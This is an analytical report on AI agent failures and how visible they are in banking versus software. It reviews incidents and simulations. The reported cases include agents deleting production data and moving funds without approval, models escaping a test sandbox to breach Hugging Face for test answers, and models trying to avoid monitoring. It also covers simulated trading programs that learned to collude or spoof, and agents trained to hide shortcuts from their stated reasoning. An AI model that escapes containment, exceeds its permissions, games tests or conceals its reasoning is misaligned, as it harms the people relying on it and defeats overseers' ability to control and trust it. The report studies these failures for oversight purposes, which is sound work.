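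The two accounts of the December outage overlap, since Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the changes. If the newspaper's sources are right, a person gave the agent too much access, and the agent used that access to delete a working system. That would be an autonomous AI failure even though a human mistake made it possible. But under DORA, a European bank could truthfully report the same event as an access-management failure, without mentioning AI.

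Amazon said nothing about the outage for two months, and the public learned of it from a leak, just as it learned of Citigroup's $81 trillion error. Large software companies may be almost as discreet as banks, in which case the software sector's reputation for openness depends mainly on small firms and individual programmers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion earlier that week by a system of autonomous AI agents. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it.

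Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. The models escaped the isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

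The intrusion therefore counts as an autonomous AI failure, although for five days it looked like deliberate misuse. A forecaster sorting incidents on July 17 would have misclassified it. Banks could easily make the same mistake, since their fraud departments are likely to assume that a criminal is behind any strange activity.

Hugging Face had no bank-style duty to validate its AI systems, but it kept good records. Its monitoring used AI to pick out suspicious signals, and the company reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. By July 29 it had published a 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026). Investigators needed nearly five months to produce the main report on the Flash Crash, though the comparison slightly favors Hugging Face because it was a single company examining its own systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI initially gave different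 accounts of how the intrusion began, and The Record notes that OpenAI did not say how long its models had access before anyone noticed.

| Case | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Explanation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably minutes to hours | Days at most | Days, for the company's reply |
| AWS, December 2025 | Probably short, since a service went down | About two months | Amazon still disputes the cause |
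| PocketOS, April 2026 | Probably minutes | About three days at most | Days, for the founder's account |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably a few days | Days | 5 days to learn whose agents they were, 13 for the longer report |

The intrusion at Hugging Face probably wasn't the first of its kind. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a list of cases involving agents, includes one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a test. That test must have happened more than two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, because the PocketOS agent was running the released model in April. Google's Gemini reportedly entered three companies' systems during a test in May. These cases seem to have become public only after Hugging Face and OpenAI came forward. Even in a lightly governed sector, failures can become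 public in a different order from the one in which they happened.

### Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation

On September 26, the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which an AI model had taken a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to avoid monitoring. Some incidents had happened in internal tests and some in the real world. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and many were not yet public. OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

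The number is less alarming than it sounds because AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave a secure environment in 1.5 percent of one set of test runs, in which leaving was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce about 10,500 attempts. But the number can't be dismissed, because some incidents did affect outsiders. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online and breached an Australian government website.

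Many of these incidents resemble near misses at a bank. The AI companies test agents on a huge scale before banks use them, and they already have tens of thousands of possible cases to study. Their records could give a supervisor earlier evidence than any bank's log, if the supervisor could see them. This weakens the case for finance as a leading indicator, which assumes that banks hold the best early records of agents' mistakes. The public lacks access to such records in both sectors, and Axios relied on unnamed sources for the total number of possible cases.

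### A security company's count

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by Cyera, which sells data security products, is one of the more detailed counts of agent failures. Cyera started with 7,246 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. Cyera used an AI model to clean and group the records, then reviewed them by hand.

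The main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. The largest category is "real-world damage", where the text and the chart disagree:

| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden errors | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Sum | 137 | 138 |

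Financial harm therefore makes up between 7 and 14 percent of the damage. This category includes money lost in any industry, such as from a runaway cloud bill, so it isn't a count of failures in the financial sector. Almost half of the cases are deletions, which Cyera links overwhelmingly to coding agents. That fits the survey evidence that software development has much more exposure than finance.

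Hidden errors, such as invented records or software tests that falsely pass, may be more relevant to banks because they are the most likely kind of mistake in a loan file or a money-laundering alert. Cyera expects them to become more common as obvious failures become easier to prevent. They account for at most about a fifth of the damage, but Cyera says its data almost certainly undercount failures that leave no trace.

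Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, after which the number jumped. It attributes the rise to companies letting coding agents work unattended. This is plausible, but each famous deletion also makes the next one easier to recognize and more likely to get press coverage. Cyera can't separate these explanations without a count of agents' actions. It also has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its report describes the damage from agents as usually irreversible, yet Lemkin and PocketOS both recovered data after deletions of the kind it describes.

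### How a case gets into a database

No scholarly study seems to have broken agent failures down by industry. The nearest substitute is an MIT tracker that uses AI to classify all the cases in the AI Incident Database, but the findings MIT highlights cover type of risk, intent and severity, not industry. The database's totals are also a poor guide to accidents with agents, because about half of the incidents were intentional and the AI systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos.

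MIT also found that only 2 percent of incidents happened before the AI system's release. Many of the incidents Axios described happened in internal tests, so the AI Incident Database presumably misses most of those. It relies on submissions from the public and experts, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting inevitably causes some sampling bias.

A case is more likely to reach a public incident database if someone outside the company can see the harm, knows that an agent caused it and is free to talk. The AI Incident Database includes one case in which an agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list and another in which an agent deleted 15 years of family photos. Both would fall far short of a major incident under DORA, but the agents' owners knew what had happened and didn't need an employer's permission to talk about it. A bank employee who saw an agent close the wrong account would usually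 need that permission.

News-based databases can also repeat a contested story until it looks well established. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) notes that Amazon blamed user error, but its AI-generated summary treats the agent's actions as central and counts at least two outages. Halamish and Tokarev also include the December outage but don't mention Amazon's objections. Both entries appear to depend on the same newspaper report, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

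These filters would make finance look safer than software development even if agents failed equally often in both. Banks do use agents more cautiously, which explains part of the difference, but nobody can tell from the databases how much is due to caution and how much to failures not being made public.

### Other people's agents in bank accounts

On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in a second *Scoop* for Axios that major US banks were detecting unauthorized AI agents in their customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which generally breaks the bank's rules. But unnamed sources said some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. CBS News also covered the story in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

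A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the report, because an agent that logs in with the customer's permission may not count as rogue, and Mills's sources said only that some banks knew of unauthorized access. Still, the report gives no number of cases and describes no loss, so it is weak evidence about how often agents exceed their instructions in bank accounts.

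Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, according to Mills. A $500 transfer at 3 a.m. could be an agent's mistake or what the customer asked for.

Agent failures would be hard to pick out from unusual behavior alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents log in to a bank's accounts 100,000 times a month and exceed their instructions in 100 of those sessions. If the bank's software flags 80 percent of those 100 sessions and 5 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, it raises 80 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alerts point to a real failure. To do much better, the bank would need to know what the customer told the agent to do, and the customer or the agent's supplier usually holds that information.

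One solution is a digital credential that identifies the agent and records what its user has authorized. The bank could then compare each action with the agent's permissions. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, interviewed Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards. Shikiar supports such credentials and thinks banks are right to limit or block agents until the credentials exist. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have each limited or blocked agents.

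Most banks have authorized read-only access for agents or are moving toward it, according to Mills. This lets an agent see a balance but not move money, so it prevents failures that could have made banks an early source of evidence. Blocked attempts could still be useful as near misses if banks record them and can tell them apart from ordinary fraud.

Banks are also trying to limit their liability. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that major US banks had told customers they might have to bear the cost of an agent's error. If banks don't expect to pay for these errors, they have less reason to investigate them, and customers who lose money have more reason to complain in public. The first well-documented wrong payment by an agent at a large bank could therefore become public through an angry post by the person affected, as the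 Replit deletion did.

### What banks learned from the technology companies

Banks have also restricted the agents they run themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks did so in response to the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents at technology firms. Several banks afterward set up internal teams to examine their systems.

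The unnamed sources told Reuters that banks were limiting how long an agent can run, which systems it can reach and which passwords it can use. Some were separating agents from critical systems and preparing to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. One source said the intrusion had discouraged banks from adopting the latest AI models.

In the visibility model, these measures lower exposure (A) and raise the share of failures that controls stop (c), both of which make public failures at banks rarer. The measures are also the clearest sign so far that finance is a lagging sector, because banks changed their practices in response to evidence from technology companies. If the new controls work, some failures that software companies have already suffered may never happen at a bank. A forecaster who used early software failures to predict the same failures in finance would then be wrong,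 even if the warning had been accurate and useful.

### No known failure of a regulated firm's own agent

There seems to be no publicly documented case in which an AI agent run by a regulated bank, insurer or broker caused harm by accident. The AI Incident Database's list of agent cases includes two South Korean banks, KB Kookmin and Shinhan, but as victims of attackers who used an AI tool to steal data. Healthcare organizations also appear in the list as victims of attackers.

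A bank's agent may well have failed without the public knowing, and SEC filings don't help rule this out because they contain no explicit references to AI incidents.

The earlier invented example gives a sense of how much we can infer from the lack of public reports. Each row below changes finance's exposure or controls and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Assumption about banks' agents | Visible failures expected in two years | Chance of seeing none |
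|---|---|---|
| Low exposure, strict controls | 0.06 | 94% |
| Same exposure as software, strict controls | 1.1 | 32% |
| Same exposure as software, equally loose controls | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |

If controls are strict, two years without a public report of a harmful agent failure at a bank would be about three times as likely with low exposure as with high exposure. That is a modest reason to think banks' exposure is low. The lack of reports would be strong evidence that banks don't use agents as freely as software companies do, assuming that one in 20 of the harmful failures banks detect becomes public. If banks hid nearly all of them, even the last row would be compatible with a lack of reports.

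The lack of public reports is not evidence that banks' agents make fewer mistakes per action. In the first row, they fail at the same rate as software companies' agents, and the public would still probably see none of their failures for two years.

### Crypto trading as a comparison

Crypto trading helps separate the effect of regulation from the effect of handling money. It is a form of finance, but in many places it is more lightly regulated than banking. A trader can connect an agent to an exchange account without asking a compliance department, and can complain publicly when the agent makes a mistake.

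Halamish and Tokarev describe a trader who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one position on the exchange Bitget. Without the trader's approval, the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a token worth about a dollar, from the trader's ordinary account to a futures account. This was nearly all the USDT available. The money still belonged to the trader, but it may have been at greater risk because money in a futures account can back leveraged bets. The case is public because the trader reported it on GitHub.

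The AI Incident Database includes another accidental case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly used a crypto wallet without permission to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. The large crypto losses in the database involve deliberate misuse. A user on X reportedly induced a trading bot called Bankrbot to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool in a $6.34 billion breach of the exchange Binance. Counting these as autonomous failures would greatly overstate how accident-prone crypto agents are.

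Two small accidents, one of them known from a single user's complaint, can't establish a failure rate, but they show that agents do move money without permission when people give them the opportunity. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made the same kind of mistake with an ordinary payment, an unauthorized $31.43 purchase through the delivery service Instacart, despite a safety rule meant to prevent it.

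Crypto traders differ from banks in more than regulation, since many are comfortable with programming and they often risk only their own money. Even so, the comparison makes it harder to argue that agents are naturally more reliable in financial work. The absence of known failures at banks more likely reflects low exposure, stricter controls and confidentiality.

### A late source or an early detector?

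The table puts the main cases in order of when the public learned about them.

| Public since | Sector | What happened | Who ran the agent | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Software | Deleted database (Replit) | A customer of the vendor | The customer's posts |
| February 2026 | Cloud computing | Outage in December 2025 (AWS) | The company itself | A leak |
| April 2026 | Software | Deleted database (PocketOS) | The company itself | The founder's post |
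| By May 2026 | Crypto trading | Unrequested transfer (Bitget) | The trader | The trader's complaint |
| July 2026 | AI development | Intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Disclosures by both companies |
| October 2026 | Banking | Agents in customers' accounts | Mostly the banks' customers | Unnamed sources |

Finance clearly lags as a source of failures. Lemkin reported an agent ignoring its instructions 15 months before Axios reported similar behavior by agents in bank accounts, and those agents generally did not belong to the banks.

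It is more plausible that finance could lead by detecting failures in other people's agents. A large bank sees agents from many companies across millions of accounts, while a customer sees one account and an AI company sees mainly its own agents. Banks already look for unusual logins and payments, so if an update made one company's agent start sending duplicate payments, several banks might notice before the company did.

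There is little sign that this has happened yet. Hugging Face, which isn't a bank, detected OpenAI's agents and told the public within days, three months before the reports about bank accounts. The banks detected agents too, but many couldn't tell whether the agents were doing anything wrong. They also didn't publish their findings, so the public depended on anonymous sources and couldn't check the claims against bank records.

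Banks could detect agent failures better if agents carried verifiable permissions and banks reported unauthorized actions to AI companies and supervisors. Their current policies make detection harder. A bank that blocks outside agents entirely protects its customers from them but learns little about how those agents behave once they have access.

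## Experiments with AI agents in financial tasks

In simulations, researchers can give AI agents more freedom than banks do, let them act any number of times, record every action and publish what goes wrong. Several recent experiments produced failures that no bank has publicly reported. It is useful to check whether a bank's validation, logs or limits would have revealed each failure, because one that they would all miss could already be happening.

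### Trading programs that learned to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) had two programs trade in a simulated market. The programs are much simpler than agents built on language models, but they choose their own orders. In each round both know what an asset is worth, and the more they buy, the higher the price they pay. The market also has "noise traders", who buy and sell at random.

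In an invented example, an asset is worth $12 more than its starting price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1.

| Shares bought | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each (competition) | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each (a perfect cartel) | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 by the first, 3,000 by the second | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both programs do better by holding back, but each could gain $2,250 by cheating. Cheating is detectable because the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6. If both programs respond to a high price by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next two rounds, the one that cheated loses $4,000, more than it gained. Economists call this response a price-trigger strategy.

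Nobody programmed that strategy into the simulation, and the programs couldn't communicate. Each one used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every order size in every situation. The situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each round, the program updates one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

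The last term rewards orders that lead to profitable situations later. At first the programs choose mostly at random, and large orders score well. As they begin to favor the highest-scoring orders, both place large ones, which lowers profits and the scores of large orders. Small orders then start to score better after a moderate price move, and because they keep the next move moderate too, the pattern sustains itself. After a big price move, large orders still score best, which works as a punishment.

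Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and measured collusion on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). With little random trading, collusion averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. A perfect cartel of two would earn 12.5 percent above that level, as the table shows. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, both did so in the next round. When they hid the last price from the programs, collusion fell to zero.

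With a lot of random trading, prices reveal little about a rival's orders, but the programs still earned collusive profits. A large order loses heavily if noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The program then lowers that order's score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. If an order does well by luck, the program keeps repeating it, and later results correct its score. Both programs end up avoiding large orders, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". In this setting, when one program was forced to deviate, the other did not react.

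A bank's controls would probably have missed both kinds of collusion. Validators often test a trading program on past prices, which can't react to its orders. Outcomes analysis would show higher profits than expected, which looks like success. Limits stop orders that are too large, but the harm here comes from orders that are too small. The logs would be complete, but each program's table holds 46,500 scores and nothing that resembles an agreement. A supervisor with both firms' orders would still need to know how much the firms would have traded if they had competed. The researchers could calculate that only because they had written the rules of the market.

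Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, disputes that this is collusion, because collusion requires a secret agreement and the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word, and Dou and colleagues accept that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. But whatever the behavior is called, the other investors lose the same money and prices become less informative. If it isn't collusion, a bank whose program behaved this way might also have no violation to report.

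A more serious doubt is whether the result depends on crude programs. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes research in which apparent collusion came from poor exploration and disappeared with more sophisticated algorithms. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs using neural networks learned to keep prices high in some runs, and did so faster than Q-learning, though these programs set prices for sellers rather than traded. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) adds that high profits are weak evidence of collusion unless researchers also find the behavior that sustains them. Dou and colleagues found such behavior only where there was little random trading.

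They describe their work as a proof of concept. Collusion weakened as they increased the number of programs toward nine, and many real markets have far more traders. They also give a warning that matters for regulators, which is that restricting a program's memory might prevent the price-trigger strategy but make the learning error worse.

### Credit programs that pass every check

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) illustrates with a simulation how a lending system can treat a group of applicants unfairly even when each of its parts passes inspection. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander but write in their own names.

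In the simulation, 200 credit programs assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin files, meaning short borrowing histories, so the programs' estimates for it are less certain. Each program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.65 for thin-file applicants and 0.30 for the others. Caution starts at about 0.3, so the penalties are initially roughly 0.20 and 0.09. If caution rose to 1, the penalties would rise to 0.65 and 0.30, and many more thin-file applicants would fall below the cutoff.

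Each program had to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same final score. Every program passed this check every time, but the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps, averaged across 20 runs. The researchers then added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the programs when it exceeded 5 points. With the monitor, the gap stayed at 5.2 percentage points.

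The researchers call this an illustration of a mechanism, and the numbers are not evidence about real lending. The programs are simple formulas, not language models. The growth in the gap is also largely built in, because each change in caution is drawn from a range centered above zero. The monitor measures the gap without error and acts without the delays a bank would face.

The word "collectively" in the title is also slightly misleading. Each program penalizes thin files on its own, so comparing one program's approval rates for the two groups would reveal a gap. The failure comes more from a weak check than from the number of programs.

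A bank's logs would contain the evidence of such a gap, but someone would have to think of sorting the decisions by length of borrowing history. Fair-lending tests usually compare legally protected groups, and people with thin files aren't one, although the groups may overlap. Even if the bank found the gap, it couldn't be sure the gap was unfair, because it has no repayment record for the people it refused. The simulation assumes that both groups are equally creditworthy. Loss limits wouldn't help, because refusing applicants doesn't cause credit losses.

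De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also compared two alarms for agents whose behavior drifts. One counted prohibited actions, and the other compared the agent's mix of actions with the expected mix. The second typically gave 65 steps of warning before a violation, compared with 12 for the first. But the researchers had made the agents change their mix of permitted actions for 70 steps before the prohibited ones increased, so most of the second alarm's advantage comes from the design of the test. Banks could check their logs to see whether real agents also change their ordinary behavior before they break a rule.

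### Programs that learned to spoof

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes simulated traders that learned spoofing, the tactic behind the 2015 charges over the Flash Crash. One program, told only to maximize profit, discovered spoofing whenever it could place and cancel orders. Another learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, the legitimate practice of continually offering to buy and sell. The first program is closer to an autonomous AI failure because nobody wanted it to manipulate the market.

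This case summarizes other simulations, including earlier work by Byrd, and gives no sample sizes or rates. It also describes two remedies. Training against a program that detects spoofing eventually turned the disguised spoofer into an honest market maker, and feedback based on known spoofing strategies made the other program spoof much less. Kurshan and colleagues propose placing such detectors beside each program, at the firm, and at the regulator, and adding independent auditors. They say in the abstract that the case study shows these controls stopping harmful behavior "in real time", but they only illustrated the system and did not build or test it.

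Spoofing would leave a much clearer record at a bank than the collusion would, since the bank logs every order and cancellation. But the record would be hard to interpret, because honest market makers also cancel orders constantly. Investigators normally look for messages or code that show an intent to cancel, and a program that found the tactic by trial and error may have neither. Limits on holdings wouldn't stop spoofing, because spoof orders rarely execute, but a cap on order size might. Validators could catch it before launch by testing the program in a simulated market whose prices respond to orders.

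### What an agent's stated reasons are worth

If an agent is built on a language model, investigators could also read the reasoning it writes before it acts. That reasoning can be wrong, as the Replit agent's account of its deletion was, or incomplete. Kurshan and colleagues warn that greater autonomy raises the risk that a model will hide aims its developers didn't intend, which would undermine even advanced testing. A more ordinary risk is that an agent penalized in training for admitting shortcuts could learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

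Suppose an agent takes 100 shortcuts a month and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. After such training, it still takes 100 but mentions only 50. A bank that looks for shortcuts only by reading the agent's reasoning would then miss 50 instead of 20, and d in the visibility model would fall. The agent would nevertheless appear safer, because the bank's reports would show fewer shortcuts.

An audit trail for an agent therefore needs to separate the log of its actions from the reasons it gives. The surrounding software can log which files the agent opened, which tools it called and what changed as a result, and the agent's training doesn't affect the accuracy of that log. The agent writes the reasons itself, and like an employee's explanation, they may be wrong. If an agent refuses a loan and cites low income, the bank can check that it opened the pay slip and read the right figure, but can't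 confirm from the explanation alone that income decided the matter.

The invented example shows what could happen but not how often. A bank that only reads an agent's reasoning puts no pressure on the agent to hide anything. The risk is greater if the bank trains the agent to produce explanations that reviewers like, or if the vendor has already done so without telling the bank. A weaker form of this pressure could arise if a bank compares several agents and keeps the one whose reasoning triggers the fewest alerts. Reasoning that reveals a shortcut is still valuable evidence, but an explanation that reveals none doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly.

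### Failures that arise between agents

Testing an agent alone can also give a misleading result. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that individually valid permissions can combine into an unauthorized chain of actions. For example, if a bank lets one agent prepare payments and another submit whatever the first prepares, together they can send money without a person's approval, which the bank never meant to allow. Agents might also copy one another, so an agent that rarely cheats alone could start to do so after it sees a teammate get credit for work the teammate didn't do.

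A bank that validated each agent separately could approve all of them in both cases. Limits on each agent's actions wouldn't stop the payment, because neither agent exceeds its own limits. The bank's logs would contain every step of the payment, but someone would have to connect the two agents' records. The bank could explain the copying only if its logs also recorded what each agent had seen of the others' work.

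Gong (2026) argues from a conceptual model in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that agents' system-wide effects depend less on their intelligence than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. The trading experiment is consistent with this, because neither program could have maintained the price-trigger strategy alone.

### Making agents comparable across firms

Banks describe their agents in different terms, so a supervisor can't easily tell whether two banks have deployed the same kind of agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and several co-authors belong to MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

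A profile states that an agent works reliably within four boundaries: how much it does without approval (scaled from T0 to T4), the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. For example, an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts might be at T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read case files, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but may not close the case or freeze an account. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the bank changes the model, the tools or the controls.

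The same form can carry stronger or weaker evidence:

| Type of profile | Who tests the agent | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Nobody; the bank compiles its documents and settings | What the bank believes it has deployed |
| Validated | The bank, in its own systems | No critical control failed in the bank's tests |
| Verified | An independent assessor, in the bank's systems | The same, without relying on the bank's testers |
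| Benchmarked (a separate label) | An independent assessor, in a shared test environment with hidden tasks | Results that can be compared between firms |

Only a benchmarked profile lets outsiders compare two banks' test results. The other types make only the descriptions comparable. However, a benchmarked profile is less realistic because its shared environment differs from either bank's systems.

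The strongest part of the proposal is its test of human approval. For an agent to qualify for T2, the bank has to show that reviewers take time over the agent's proposals, edit some and reject others. A setting that requires someone to click "approve" isn't enough. The bank can also plant harmless errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent moves to T3. In surveys, by contrast, firms mostly report the autonomy they intended to give their agents.

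Profiles would have caught only some of the failures in the experiments. The colluding traders took no prohibited action, and a test of one bank's program would not include its rival's. Profiles do not cover fairness, so the credit programs could have passed. The tests do cover prohibited actions, so they could catch spoofing if someone writes a scenario that provokes it. They also treat a group of connected agents as one system, so they could reveal a chain of actions like the one that led to the unapproved payment.

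Nobody seems to have tested the profiles yet. The paper is a working draft that reports no pilot results. The first step in its plan is to check whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. It also lists, as a research question, whether profiles predict real incidents. Forecasters would benefit most immediately from a better measure of exposure, since a bank with a profile for every agent would know how many can move money without approval. The public would benefit only if banks or supervisors published the totals.

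### From a possible failure to a frequent one

Experiments can show that a type of failure is possible before it happens in any industry. For example, no regulator appears to have announced a case of trading programs that learned to collude without instructions, but supervisors can already look for one. But real cases sometimes come before simulations. Traders were using programs to spoof real markets by 2010, and the main new finding of the later simulations was that a program can discover the tactic by itself.

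Experiments don't show how often agents fail in actual use, because researchers choose conditions that make failure likely enough to study. Suppose an experiment found that half of all agents cheated right after they saw another agent cheat successfully. If one in 10,000 of a bank's agent actions came right after an agent saw this, imitation would cause 50 failures per million actions. If it were one in 100, there would be 5,000. A forecaster couldn't learn from the experiment which figure is closer, because the researchers would have arranged for the agents to see the cheat.

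The same problem affects the trading result. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. Even 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading hours at one round a second, though less than a day at a thousand rounds a second. A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, but a program that learned to coordinate with simulated rivals might not coordinate with real ones.

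Published experiments are also a selected group, because simulations in which nothing goes wrong make less interesting papers. The papers on spoofing and lending argue for new systems of control, and the failures they report help to justify those systems.

A bank could get much closer to a real failure rate by checking the work of the agents it already uses. Reviewers would redo a random sample of completed tasks from the original documents and compare the results. If they found 12 serious errors in 10,000 loan files, the rate would be about 0.12 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.06 to 0.21 percent. Such a review would cost far more than a simulation and would measure only errors the reviewers could recognize.
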